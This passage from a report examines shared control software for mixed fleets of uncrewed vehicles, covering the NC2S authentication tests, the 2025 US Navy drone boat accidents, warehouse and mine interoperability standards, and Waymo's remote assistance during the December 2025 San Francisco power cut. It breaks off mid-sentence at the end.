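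Each message also carries a timestamp and a 16-byte code. The key for this code works for only one connection, in one direction, so a stolen key does not give access to the rest of the fleet. NC2S leaves encryption to the radio or network that carries the messages.

The commander can transfer a vehicle in two ways. The first is for when the new station has no connection to the vehicle. The commander broadcasts a list that cancels the old station's credential, the vehicle closes its connection to that station, and the new station connects with its own credential. This method suits cases where the old station must lose all access, perhaps because an enemy has captured it.

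If both stations are already connected, the commander sends new credentials that give one station control and limit the other to monitoring. The existing connections and keys stay in place. Either way, a station cannot take control of a vehicle without the commander's signature.

### Delays over Wi-Fi and tactical radio

Rebolo and colleagues tested NC2S on four Windows computers, which stood in for the commander, two control stations and the vehicle. They compared Wi-Fi with encrypted Rohde & Schwarz HR-5000H tactical radios, set to a robust mode that carries at most 10 kilobits a second. The radios replaced Wi-Fi only between the commander and the stations, while the link from station to vehicle always used Wi-Fi. The team repeated each connection and handover test seven times.

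| Operation | All Wi-Fi | Commander's links by radio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message there and back | 5.5 ms | 840–968 ms | About 150–175 times |
| Connecting commander to station | 298 ms | 16.1 s | 54 times |
| Handover by cancelling and reconnecting | 275–304 ms | 1.20–1.82 s | 4–6 times |
| Handover by changing permissions | 49–87 ms | 0.97–1.84 s | About 20 times |

Rebolo and colleagues put the radio's delay at about a hundred times that of Wi-Fi. This is roughly right for a single message but much too high for a handover, which still used Wi-Fi for the last link. Over Wi-Fi, changing permissions is several times faster than reconnecting, but over the radio the two methods take about the same time. A commander with slow radios could therefore choose between them based on security alone.

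A boat at 30 knots travels about 28 metres in 1.84 seconds. The handover figures must be for a commander who is already connected to the stations, because connecting to one by radio takes 16 seconds, and the boat would travel almost 250 metres in that time. The researchers also calculated the handover ranges from separate timings and left out the commander's own reaction time. The ranges do not show how long a vehicle had two controllers or no controller.

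The security calculations added little delay, since each computer processed a message in one to three milliseconds. The bottleneck was the radio, which carried about 5 kilobits a second when the vehicle's full telemetry needed about 32. To avoid overloading the radio, the station forwarded only heartbeats and positions to the commander, every ten seconds. A boat at 30 knots travels 154 metres between reports, so the commander could not safely steer it around a swimmer, though they could still decide who controls it.

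NC2S rejects messages outside a 400-millisecond time window to prevent replays, but messages took about 400 milliseconds to travel one way over the radio. Average losses stayed below 1.3 per cent in the tests. On a worse link, NC2S could reject genuine orders for being late, so a buyer should check the window under those conditions.

### Four computers and no opponent

These experiments measured how fast NC2S works for authorised users. The claim that it would stop an attacker rests on an informal argument about each type of attack. That argument assumes the commander's terminal is secure, but anyone who took over the terminal could sign valid credentials for the whole fleet. Rebolo and colleagues recognise the commander as a single point of failure and propose letting other trusted people sign credentials too. They also call for trials with real vehicles and better defences against flooding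 attacks on the network.

Repeating a test a thousand times would give a good estimate of how often a radio loses messages, but not of how often an opponent would succeed, because an opponent studies the system to find a condition that nobody tested, or bribes someone who has a password. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) considers hostile drones inside a swarm that behave normally for a time to pass the swarm's checks. Such a drone could easily pass a test that lasts only an afternoon.

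Buyers can hire specialists to attack the system, which is a much better test than a demonstration. Any break-in reveals a real weakness, but a hostile state with more time and no rules might succeed where the specialists failed.

### The link beside the layer

The layer can check only the orders that pass through it. Suppose an operator on the coast has a well-protected account, but each quadcopter still accepts unsigned commands over the manufacturer's radio link. Someone using that link bypasses the layer's passwords, permissions and records. The operator may see only that a quadcopter has left its search area.

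Settings can leave such a gap by accident. ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* explains that users can choose which ports require signed commands, but that USB connections always accept unsigned ones. A technician could protect the port that the layer uses and forget the one for a spare radio. Whoever assembles the fleet should list every route to each vehicle, then close or protect each route.

Old vehicles are harder to secure. If the adapter runs on the ground, the layer can authenticate an order only as far as the adapter, which then sends it over the maker's original radio link. If that link has no authentication, the vehicle cannot verify that the order came from the adapter. NC2S avoids this by putting a proxy on the vehicle, so that only the short connection to the autopilot is unprotected, but a small or old aircraft may have no room for another computer.

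An encrypted radio can protect that last stretch without changing the autopilot. But as Rebolo and colleagues point out, it cannot stop a captured station from sending orders. The owner of an old vehicle may have to accept partial protection and limit where the vehicle can go.

### Defences and what they cost

Giving each vehicle separate credentials limits what a thief can do with one stolen key. The main drawback is the extra work. PX4 does not change keys automatically or allow changes while a vehicle is armed (its motors are ready to run). If a technician needs five minutes per vehicle, changing the keys takes 25 minutes for the coastal fleet and 25 hours for 300 vehicles. NC2S renews credentials automatically, which saves this work but makes the commander's terminal more valuable to an attacker.

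Stronger signatures can also take longer to transmit. *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2* lists one signature designed to resist quantum computers at 4,627 bytes. Sending it at 5 kilobits a second would take 7.4 seconds, which might be acceptable once at the start of a mission but not with every order.

Limits on each account would have contained the vacuum fault. In the coastal search, an operator using one account might be allowed to move any single vehicle within the search area but need a colleague's approval to send all five somewhere new. Orders to stop should not need approval, because waiting for it takes time. Each vehicle's own geofence should apply whichever account is used to give the order.

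An independent stop channel needs its own key, or a stranger could use it to halt the fleet. If the channel carries only safe commands, someone who steals the key still cannot steer the vehicles. The channel also gives the crew another radio to charge, carry and test before each mission.

A vehicle that checks the maker's signature on an update can reject a tampered download even if it came from the maker's web address. In July 2026 an attacker took control of the web domain of CubePilot, which makes flight controllers, and the company told customers not to install firmware downloaded during a two-day period. SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026) reports that the attacker also obtained certificates that could make a false site look genuine. PX4 can check signatures, but a maker that loses its signing key can no longer update the vehicle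 without special equipment. Signatures also give no protection if an attacker gets into the maker's systems and signs malware there.

Keeping the makers' own controllers as a fallback lets the crew carry on when it no longer trusts the layer. Someone has to keep the controllers charged and updated, and operators need regular practice on all three. The fallback requires a native link that works without the layer, so this link needs its own key or a switch that keeps it off until the crew needs it. Connecting the three controllers in turn takes time, so the operator on the coast should start with the boats, as in the fog.

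## The US Navy drone boat failures of 2025

Between May and July 2025, three US Navy tests of drone boats off California went wrong, and no published account attributes the failures to an attacker. In May, boats stopped at sea and crews had to tow them home. In June, a boat under tow accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. In July, one drone boat ran over another.

Some of the boats ran software from a company that had not built them. BlackSea Technologies makes the GARC, a fast boat about five metres long. Anduril and L3Harris, a large defence contractor, had each written software that let GARCs operate by themselves, according to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). These accidents are relevant to mixed fleets even where the boats were all of one type, because an interoperability layer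 also sends one company's orders to another company's vehicle.

### May: the boats stop

In May 2025, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's command software, when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal reported the failure six months later, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reprints part of the story. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* gives the Journal's count as more than a dozen idled boats, so some of the 30 may have kept working.

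The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely. But four sailors cited safety violations in a routine follow-up report, which the Journal saw, and said that Anduril had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and checked.

Anduril does not dispute that its tests had problems. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company explained that large integration events join systems built on different assumptions. It gave the example of several boats that crews towed to shore because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed.

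These accounts do not establish whether Lattice or the boats' own software triggered the idling. The boats' software seems more likely, since the boats rejected what they received. If so, a native protection may have worked as intended, because a boat that cannot interpret its orders should not continue at speed. If only one boat stops, a support crew can collect it.

The same protection creates drifting obstacles when a dozen boats stop together. The Journal reported that the idle boats quickly became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Even at half a knot, a drifting boat moves more than 900 metres in an hour. If two towboats had to collect 13 boats and each tow took an hour, the last boat would drift for six hours before its tow began.

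Each boat could instead fall back to moving slowly to its own waiting area while it keeps broadcasting its position. That would require navigation that still works when the boat rejects the layer's commands. It would also be the wrong response if the navigation had caused the problem, so the boat's native software would need to distinguish a bad order from bad position data.

### 23 June: a boat on a tow line

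In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a spokesperson for NAVWAR, the Navy's information warfare command, said the June accident happened at about 3:28 p.m. in Channel Islands Harbor Marina. A support boat was towing the drone boat out of the harbour. A preliminary investigation indicated that the drone boat "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. The support boat's captain went into the water but declined medical attention.

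NAVWAR did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had produced the command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) says a human participant sent it, but the official statement does not.

Manson reports that crews had put the drones' engines in neutral and turned off their autonomy mode, because nobody was supposed to enable it until the boats were well out to sea. According to the safety investigation Manson describes, an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled a safety lock meant to prevent the boat from switching into autonomy mode. The mode then came on, though Manson does not explain in the passage what switched it on.

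In that mode, L3Harris's software required the boat to stay 80 metres from all other objects. That rule is sensible at sea, but this boat was tied to a towboat. It sped away, slowed, sped up again and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. The captain had no way to take control of the drone boat.

The drone then turned back towards the capsized boat and advanced at speed, although the 80-metre separation rule should have kept it away. A second captain steered between the drone and the captain in the water, and a third towboat pulled the first captain out. All this took three minutes. Manson says the reasons for the drone's return remain unclear, so the mistaken message and the separation rule are only part of the explanation.

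In April the Navy told residents that authorised personnel would control the boats remotely as they left and re-entered harbour (Verbis, 2025, *Increase in Small Boat Activity, around Naval Base Ventura County, Local Harbors*). Remote control requires a live link to each boat. On 23 June such a link carried the mistaken message to a boat that was supposed to be inert, and the person closest to the danger had no stop control.

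### July: one boat runs over another

There is no official explanation for the July collision, but Reuters obtained video of it. During a test, a boat made by Saronic, a rival of BlackSea, stalled unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a BlackSea boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Two sources verified the footage, and the name GARC-096 is visible on one boat. The Navy and both companies declined to comment.

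The Maritime Executive, which identified the stalled boat by sight as a Saronic Corsair, adds that the GARC hit a wave just before the impact and appeared to continue on its course afterwards. The GARC can run by remote control or autonomously. Neither the video nor Reuters' reporting shows which mode was in use, and Reuters does not say whose software was running on either boat.

Investigators would therefore need the GARC's records to determine the cause. Its sensors might have missed the Corsair, which would suggest a fault in the vehicle. It might have detected the Corsair but had no instruction to avoid it, which would suggest a fault in the autonomy software. Or a person might have been steering it with a delayed picture of its surroundings. The published evidence fits all three explanations.

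A shared software layer could have helped by marking the Corsair as stopped and ordering every other boat to stay away. That would have worked only if the layer had received the Corsair's status and the GARC had carried out the order.

### Interface failure and its rivals

An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error together caused the June and July accidents. The source said the causes included breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomous software. Reuters did not publish the technical details, and the source may have had reasons to favour one explanation.

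The table compares this interface explanation with the alternatives.

| Explanation | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure at the interface | Likely, because the boats rejected their inputs | Likely, because a remote message removed the lock and the software did not allow for the tow line | Possible, but only the anonymous source supports it |
| Operator error | Possible, because sailors blamed the configuration, which a person may have set | Yes, according to Manson's account of the investigation | Possible, but no details are public |
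| Immature vehicle | Little sign of it | Little sign of it, though the drone's return is unexplained | Possible, because one boat stalled and the other did not avoid it |
| Poor test procedure | Possible, if nobody had tested the configuration on a few boats first | Likely, because the link was live and the towboat had no stop control | Likely, because a boat was moving fast near a stalled one |

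More than one explanation can apply to the same failure. In June, the operator made a mistake, but a single message should not have been enough to remove the protection from a boat under tow. Retraining the operator would not stop someone else from making the same mistake.

The repairs are probably the best clue to the cause. According to Isegoria, after the June accident engineers added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands and made the boats show prominently which mode they were in. These changes affect how people and outside software control the boat, so the engineers evidently saw a weakness there. Anduril says the repair in May was to software. Nobody has described a repair after the July collision, so the interface explanation is much weaker for that incident.

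The June accident is also only indirect evidence about mixed fleets. The test compared two companies' software on the same type of boat, and the accident could have happened with a single drone or in a fleet made up entirely of GARCs. The same mistake on a maker's own console might start an engine too. However, a boat without the added autonomy software would not have had the 80-metre rule that drove the drone away from the towboat.

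### A paused contract and the companies' replies

After the July collision, DIU, the Pentagon unit that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth close to $20 million, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. DIU declined to comment, and neither the Pentagon nor L3Harris has publicly given a reason for the pause. The timing suggests a connection with the accidents but doesn't show that L3Harris's software caused the July collision.

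The paused contract covered autonomous software used to control some of the boats. L3Harris also sells AMORPHOUS, which it developed to manage thousands of autonomous vehicles at once, according to *IMS President Jon Rambeau* (Rambeau, 2025). Reuters does not name the software under the contract, so it may or may not have been AMORPHOUS.

Toby Magsig, who oversees L3Harris's autonomy software, told Reuters that the company stands behind its product's "safety, integrity and capability". L3Harris said that the operator who made the mistake in the June accident did not work for the company, and that its software had shown it could control a mix of vehicles from different manufacturers. Both statements may be true, but the operator's employer did not affect how the boat behaved after the message arrived, and software that can control boats from many manufacturers can still lack a safe response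 to being towed.

Anduril's reply was more combative. *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, as saying that established contractors were "fighting dirty" against a company that threatened their business. Anduril wrote that "we do fail … a lot" and compared its setbacks to a Starship rocket blowing up on launch. The company says that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. Albergotti sympathised, writing that a company is doing very well if its worst problem is that products sometimes fail in testing.

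This argument has considerable merit. Engineers cannot think of every combination in advance, and it is better to discover a bad configuration in a harbour full of support boats than in a war. Companies that hide failures or avoid hard tests would look safer while learning less. An accident led to two real improvements, the button and the mode display, and Manson reports that rival companies would start sharing safety lessons.

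The argument that tests should produce failures is strongest when a failure can damage only equipment. Rocket companies clear people from the area before a launch, but in June the captain at the other end of the rope ended up in the water with the drone approaching. The sailors' warning in May was also about danger to people, so the argument does not answer it. Testers can try ambitious software and still keep people out of reach of a moving boat.

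Learning from failures also requires drawing general lessons from them. In May, idle boats became a hazard to other vessels, and in July a moving boat struck a stalled one. Anduril may have completely fixed the fault in Lattice, and no public evidence links Lattice to that collision. But if organisers had treated any boat stopping near others as a hazard, they would have had a reason to keep the GARC well away from other boats.

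### Three accidents and no denominator

The reports show that large numbers of boats can reject commands from shared software, that a mistaken remote command can endanger people, and that a moving drone boat can fail to avoid a stalled one. They do not show how often these failures happen, because nobody has published how many hours the boats ran.

BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by August 2025, according to The Maritime Executive. Three accidents would be a terrible record if the boats in the test programme ran for a total of 1,000 hours, but the rate would be a hundred times lower if they ran for 100,000. Even if the total hours were known, three accidents are so few that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number over that time runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. The highest plausible rate is therefore about 14 times the lowest.

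Anduril's spokesperson described the failures that Reuters documented in November 2025 as isolated examples across hundreds of tests, and said that the company's Altius aircraft had flown more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed. Hours flown by one type of aircraft are also weak evidence of how often a dozen boats reject commands together.

Published accidents are also a selected sample, because journalists are more likely to hear about a capsized boat than about 20 boats that return as planned. Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm* describes a Navy demonstration in which eight small boats operated with minimal human input under one software package, Leviathan. The Navy announced that success itself, so the two kinds of report are biased in opposite directions. Public databases do not correct these biases. AI Incident Database's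 *Incident 1561* (2026), which covers the June accident, is based on a single news article and was created a year after the event.

It is just as hard to tell whether separate controllers would have done better. In May, a Lattice fault could not have stopped boats running only their makers' software. But launching 30 boats from separate controllers would have required more operators or more switching between screens, with more chances for mistakes. In July, separate controllers might have made the collision more likely, because the person watching the GARC might have had no warning that the Corsair had stalled. A fair comparison would put the same boats through the same launches and faults under both arrangements, and count near misses as well as collisions.

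### The links and boats since then

The boats could also stop together because they shared a communications link. According to Jeans, the satellite outage that left two dozen boats drifting in August 2025 was one of several Navy test disruptions linked to Starlink. A Navy report had noted in April that Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". Futurism's *Hefty Payload* reports that another series of tests before the August outage had poor connections, for reasons that remain unknown.

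A test with one boat could easily miss the April problem. A link that can carry one boat's data may slow down when 20 boats share it, so tests need as many boats as the real fleet. Starlink advertises average uptime of more than 99.9 per cent, but even 99.9 per cent allows almost nine hours of outage a year. Its nearly 10,000 satellites make the network hard for an enemy to destroy, but they did not prevent a global outage.

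A second link would help if it failed for different reasons than the first. According to Jeans, the Navy also reported technical issues with radios from two other suppliers, Silvus and Viasat, so a backup needs testing under the same load. The Pentagon's chief information officer said the department uses multiple resilient systems for its broad network, but neither the Navy nor SpaceX responded to requests for comment.

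The Navy kept using drone boats after these failures. In June 2026 a Saronic boat rescued a helicopter crew from the sea (Novelly, 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*). The next month the Navy confirmed the GARC's first live-fire training exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). A year earlier, the creators of Replicator, the $1 billion Pentagon drone programme that ran the June 2025 test, were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel, according to Manson.

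In at least one case, the Navy has also tested a vessel more extensively before buying it. According to Schuler (2026), in *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel*, the Navy put Saronic's 55-metre vessel through more than 140 scenarios at sea before awarding the company a production contract. But testing one vessel cannot show what happens when a dozen stop together.

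Lattice has continued to spread, and is set to become the backbone of nearly every major American counter-drone programme, according to Fortune (2026). In October 2026, Anduril and the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai demonstrated Lattice off California with VAone, HD Hyundai's ship software, according to Naval News' *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Integrated VAone and Lattice USV Autonomy* (2026). The demonstration succeeded, and it tested the kind of link between two software systems that seems to have failed in May 2025. To learn whether that link is now safer, a buyer would want to see VAone reject a command from Lattice while other vessels are close by.

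No military accident from 2026 appears to have been publicly traced to shared control software. This is only mildly reassuring. The May 2025 failure took six months to reach the press and the August outage took eight, so an accident in the summer of 2026 could easily still be unknown to the public.

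## What civil fleets show about shared control and remote supervision

Warehouse robots, delivery drones and robotaxis are in daily use, and some of their operators must give regulators the kind of figures that the US Navy has not published for its unmanned boats. Warehouses mostly provide evidence on whether one software layer can connect vehicles from different makers. Delivery drones and robotaxis are more relevant to whether a few people can supervise many vehicles.

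### Factory robots that drive on released track

A factory may have tow tractors from one maker and forklifts from another in the same aisles. The German car and machinery industry associations, VDA and VDMA, wrote an interface called VDA 5050 so that one program, known as fleet control, can direct them all. VDA (2026) announced version 3.0 in April 2026, after seven years of development.

Fleet control treats the floor as a network of points (nodes) joined by stretches of route (edges). An order lists the nodes and edges in sequence, with any actions on the way, such as picking up a load. According to VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), an order can have two parts. The "base" is the route that fleet control has released for the robot to drive. The "horizon" is the route it plans for later, which the robot may not enter yet.

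Suppose an aisle has nodes A to E, ten metres apart. Fleet control releases A to C and puts D and E in the horizon. If a forklift is crossing at D, fleet control waits. The robot drives 20 metres to C and stops there until fleet control releases more of the route.

Fleet control cannot take back a stretch of route it has released, because the message might not arrive over the wireless network. It can send a cancellation, but VDA warns that this is unreliable for the same reason. A robot that loses its connection continues to the last released node and stops, so whoever plans the floor knows in advance the furthest point it will reach.

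This would be useful on the coast, where a boat that misses an order to stop may continue along its whole route. But a boat at 30 knots covers 200 metres of released water in 13 seconds, so it would need either frequent renewals over a good link or a long stretch of water to itself.

The robot sends back one status message that covers its progress, battery, errors, operating mode and safety state, and its position if it can determine it. It sends this whenever something important changes, and at least every 30 seconds. It also supplies a factsheet with its size and limits. A mixed fleet at sea would need this kind of capability declaration.

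The robot's own software works out where the robot is, drives the route, and stops the robot if it leaves a corridor that fleet control has set. It can also pause a job when something enters the protective field around the robot. VDA says its interface is not a safety standard. The interface does not cover safety requirements, cybersecurity or who is responsible for safe operation, so a factory that buys only compliant robots must still address all three.

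VDA requires every robot to support a pause function, and some robots have a physical button that triggers the same pause. Fleet control can restart a robot that a person paused with the button, if the owner has configured the robot to allow it. A worker who reaches under a forklift for a dropped box should therefore not treat the button as an emergency stop.

Taking over a robot by hand carries a similar risk. The robot deletes its order in "manual" mode, but in "intervened" mode it keeps the order and resumes it when the worker hands back control. A worker who has just steered the robot out of the way may then see it drive off again.

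### Optional features and unequal stops

Robot makers can choose which optional parts of VDA 5050 to support. If an order contains an optional field that a robot cannot use, the robot must reject the order and report a critical error that names the field. This is safer than ignoring the field, which is what PX4 does with the number of orbits.

The drawback is that robots may stand idle. VDA defines a critical error as one that prevents the robot from continuing its current order, and the robot must not drive until it has dealt with the problem. An update that made fleet control use one new optional field could therefore halt every robot from one maker while the others kept working.

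Robots can respond differently even to a mandatory command. When fleet control cancels an order, a robot that plans its own path has to stop as soon as possible, but a robot that follows fixed lines may continue to the next suitable node. If that node is on a crossing that the cancellation was meant to keep clear, the robot may still drive onto the crossing.

### Two robots in one corridor

A deadlock occurs when vehicles block each other and each waits for another to move. VDA expects fleet control to detect and resolve deadlocks but leaves the method to the supplier. That is reasonable where one program directs every robot. In a hospital or office building, though, each maker may supply its own fleet manager, and there may be nobody with authority over all of them.

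Open-RMF is an open-source framework for buildings where robots from several makers share lifts, doors and corridors. Open Robotics, which developed it, expects most large buildings to be like this. Open-RMF leaves each maker's fleet manager in place. According to ROSCon's *The State of Open RMF*, the fleets publish their intended routes in a common schedule, and their adapters negotiate when two routes conflict.

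How well Open-RMF can coordinate robots from different makers depends on how much control each maker allows. It can fully direct some fleets, only pause and resume others, and only receive information from "read only" fleets. Open Robotics' *RMF Core Overview* warns that a shared space can have only one read-only fleet, because two or more make deadlock nearly impossible to avoid.

If a read-only cleaning robot enters a corridor wide enough for only one robot, Open-RMF can hold a delivery robot at the other end until the cleaning robot comes out. If the delivery robot is also read-only, Open-RMF can track both robots as they enter and predict where they will meet, but it cannot stop either of them.

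Makers do not always want to allow more control. Brian Gerkey of Open Robotics said that the project "got very limited information" from them, either for technical reasons or because they were unwilling, according to Robotics 24/7's *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs*. A buyer of drones or boats should expect the same limits and settle the level of control in the contract, before two makers' vehicles have to share a channel.

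Open Robotics' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a fleet's adapter normally works out when a door needs to open and sends the command. But for robots that accept only pause and resume, the robot's maker has to provide the door and lift connections, according to a reply in the thread *Feature and limitation of traffic-light adapter*. Two fleets may then request the same lift through different software, and the building's operator has to make sure that both cannot claim it at once.

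Robots also differ in shape. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) notes that many planning methods check only whether two robots would occupy the same point on the map, or use a simplified outline of each robot. A large stacker robot takes up far more floor than a small cart, and sweeps through still more when it turns. So even if a plan never puts two robots at the same point at once, the stacker can still hit a cart parked at the next point.

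*World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (2026) describes a deadlock caused by two vehicles having different pictures of their surroundings. In a simulation, giving authority to the vehicle with the better picture prevented the deadlock, including when the researchers connected their software through VDA 5050. They tested one scenario with two vehicles and assumed that the software deciding between them never failed.

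These sources explain how deadlocks happen but not how often on working sites. Public reports of robots from different makers blocking each other seem to be scarce, perhaps because staff can usually walk over and move one. In a warehouse, a deadlock mostly causes delays, but two boats that wait for each other at sea may drift.

### Haul trucks in open-pit mines

Mines put the common interface elsewhere, between two systems rather than between a control program and individual trucks. ISO's *Autonomous system and fleet management system interoperability* (2024), also known as ISO 23725, connects the mine's fleet management system, which assigns trucks to loads, to the autonomous haulage system that runs the driverless trucks. The two systems exchange maps, task assignments, telemetry and production data.

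This leaves more control with the truck supplier than VDA 5050 leaves with the robot maker, because the fleet management system does not have to release each stretch of road. It is the closest civil match for an orchestrator that hands whole tasks to vehicles. The ISO standard does not cover authentication or cybersecurity. It also states that safe operation depends on further information that the two suppliers have to agree on, so two compliant products are not automatically safe together.

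| Interface | What it connects | Who directs the movement | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDA 5050 | Fleet control and each robot | Fleet control releases the route, and the robot drives it | Safety requirements, deadlock methods, cybersecurity |
| Open-RMF | Makers' fleet managers, lifts and doors | Depends on what each maker allows | Doors and lifts for robots that only pause and resume |
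| ISO 23725 | A mine's fleet management and autonomous haulage systems | The autonomous haulage system | Safe operation of the trucks, cybersecurity |

The three interfaces are good evidence that shared software can direct vehicles from different makers, but they operate in conditions that a coast does not offer. The owner of a warehouse or mine controls the site, maps it in advance and decides who may enter. Ground vehicles can usually stop safely, and no opponent is jamming the network.

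### Delivery drones and a rule in waiting

Delivery companies want one person to supervise many drones flying out of sight of anyone on the ground. In the United States, small drones can fly this way only to a limited extent, under waivers and exemptions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. According to AIN (2026), it would let drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) fly routinely below 400 feet without case-by-case permission.

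The proposal sets conditions for the operator as well as the aircraft. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists training programmes, detailed records, staff who are qualified and fit for duty, and cybersecurity policies. Some staff would need a security check by the Transportation Security Administration. These conditions are sensible, but they do not settle how many drones one person can watch, and even a qualified, well-rested person can have too many.

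An executive order gave the FAA 240 days to finish the rule. DroneXL (2026) puts that deadline at 1 February 2026 and DLA Piper puts it at 2 April, but both dates passed without a final rule. According to DroneXL, the most contested provision would change which aircraft has to give way when a drone and a crewed aircraft meet at low altitude. The FAA reopened comments on this provision and on collision avoidance in January.

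Harrison (2026) reports in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that on 10 July 2026 the FAA sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, without making the text public. CSIS's later *Beyond Line of Sight* describes the rule as still under review. The final conditions may therefore differ from the proposed ones.

For now, companies rely on individual approvals. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven drone operators certificated under Part 135, the rules for smaller air carriers. A staffing ratio that the FAA accepts for one of them would depend on that company's drones, software and routes. Replacing half the fleet with another maker's aircraft that respond differently to a lost link would undermine the case for the ratio.

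Rules for civil boats are even less settled. Gilissen writes that jurisdictions and companies often apply different standards to uncrewed vessels, which makes it harder to operate across several regions. Survey boats would otherwise be a better comparison for coastal operations than any warehouse system, because their operators also deal with weather, traffic and changing underwater conditions.

### Seventy people and three thousand cars

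Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, so even a fully occupied agent could give each vehicle no more than 84 seconds an hour.

Waymo's agents answer questions from the cars rather than watching them, so 43 is not a fan-out in the sense used for drone pilots. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a question, and it can accept or reject the agent's advice. The software also has to detect when the car needs help, whereas an operator on the coast may have to spot a drifting boat that has reported nothing.

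A car's ability to reject a remote agent's advice may not fully protect it from the agent's mistakes. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies in 2026, says an NTSB investigation involving a Waymo car casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### The night the traffic lights failed

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The outage was a real case of the coastal fog problem, in which every vehicle needs help at once.

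Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, which added to the traffic jams.

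According to Waymo (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the first lights failed around noon and the cars coped for several hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up parking its cars or bringing them back. One manager later told a city hearing that Waymo had not stopped at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations (The Voice of San Francisco).

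Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, about two per car on average, and more than 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the city's transport authority (SFCTA), says that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, which matches the remaining 4 per cent. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with cars.

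These figures exist because California's regulator had already defined a "stoppage event" and required companies to count each one. Waymo still treated the number as confidential at first. The count also includes stops for ordinary traffic, so it is impossible to tell how many stops the power cut caused without the figure for a normal Saturday.

According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes. The hotline was overwhelmed along with the agents, so the city lost its means of reporting blocked roads while the roads were filling up.

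### Too few people, or a badly managed queue

The averages suggest that a shortage of agents was only part of Waymo's problem. If most of the 7,000 crossings took place in the six hours before the suspension, there were about 20 a minute. Even if each had taken a full minute of an agent's time, about 20 agents could have handled the average load. Waymo's agents also served other cities, and the number on duty that evening is not public, but the timing of the requests and the handling of the queue probably mattered as much as the total number of requests.

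Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, similarly speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies may lack good ways to sort and assign requests when they receive more than their staff can answer. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers a request from the car at the back of such a jam cannot get it moving until somebody frees the car at the front.

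A shared layer could help with this because it tracks every vehicle's position. On the coast, it could put a request from a boat blocking the channel ahead of one from a boat idling in open water. But if the layer handled each request separately, the operator would have the same problem as Waymo's agents.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. I think the two are hard to separate here, because the cars' software determined when they requested help and where they waited, and so created the work that management failed to handle.

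Waymo's fleet comes from one company, so this case provides no evidence about connecting vehicles from different makers. Having a uniform fleet may even have made the spike in requests worse, because every car followed the same rule about when to send one. In a mixed fleet, some vehicles might have sent requests earlier and others not at all, which would have spread the requests out. But the operator would then have had to answer different kinds of requests from each type of vehicle.

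Waymo's communications also kept working, and nobody was attacking its fleet. Smith points out that if the power cut had knocked out the mobile network, the cars could not have received any help. An enemy who understood the confirmation rule could trigger it across a whole fleet, for example by creating conditions in which the vehicles' software has low confidence, and then attack while the operator works through the queue of requests.

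### What Waymo changed

"Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," Waymo's Sam Cooper said of the power cut, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The company has since made several changes:

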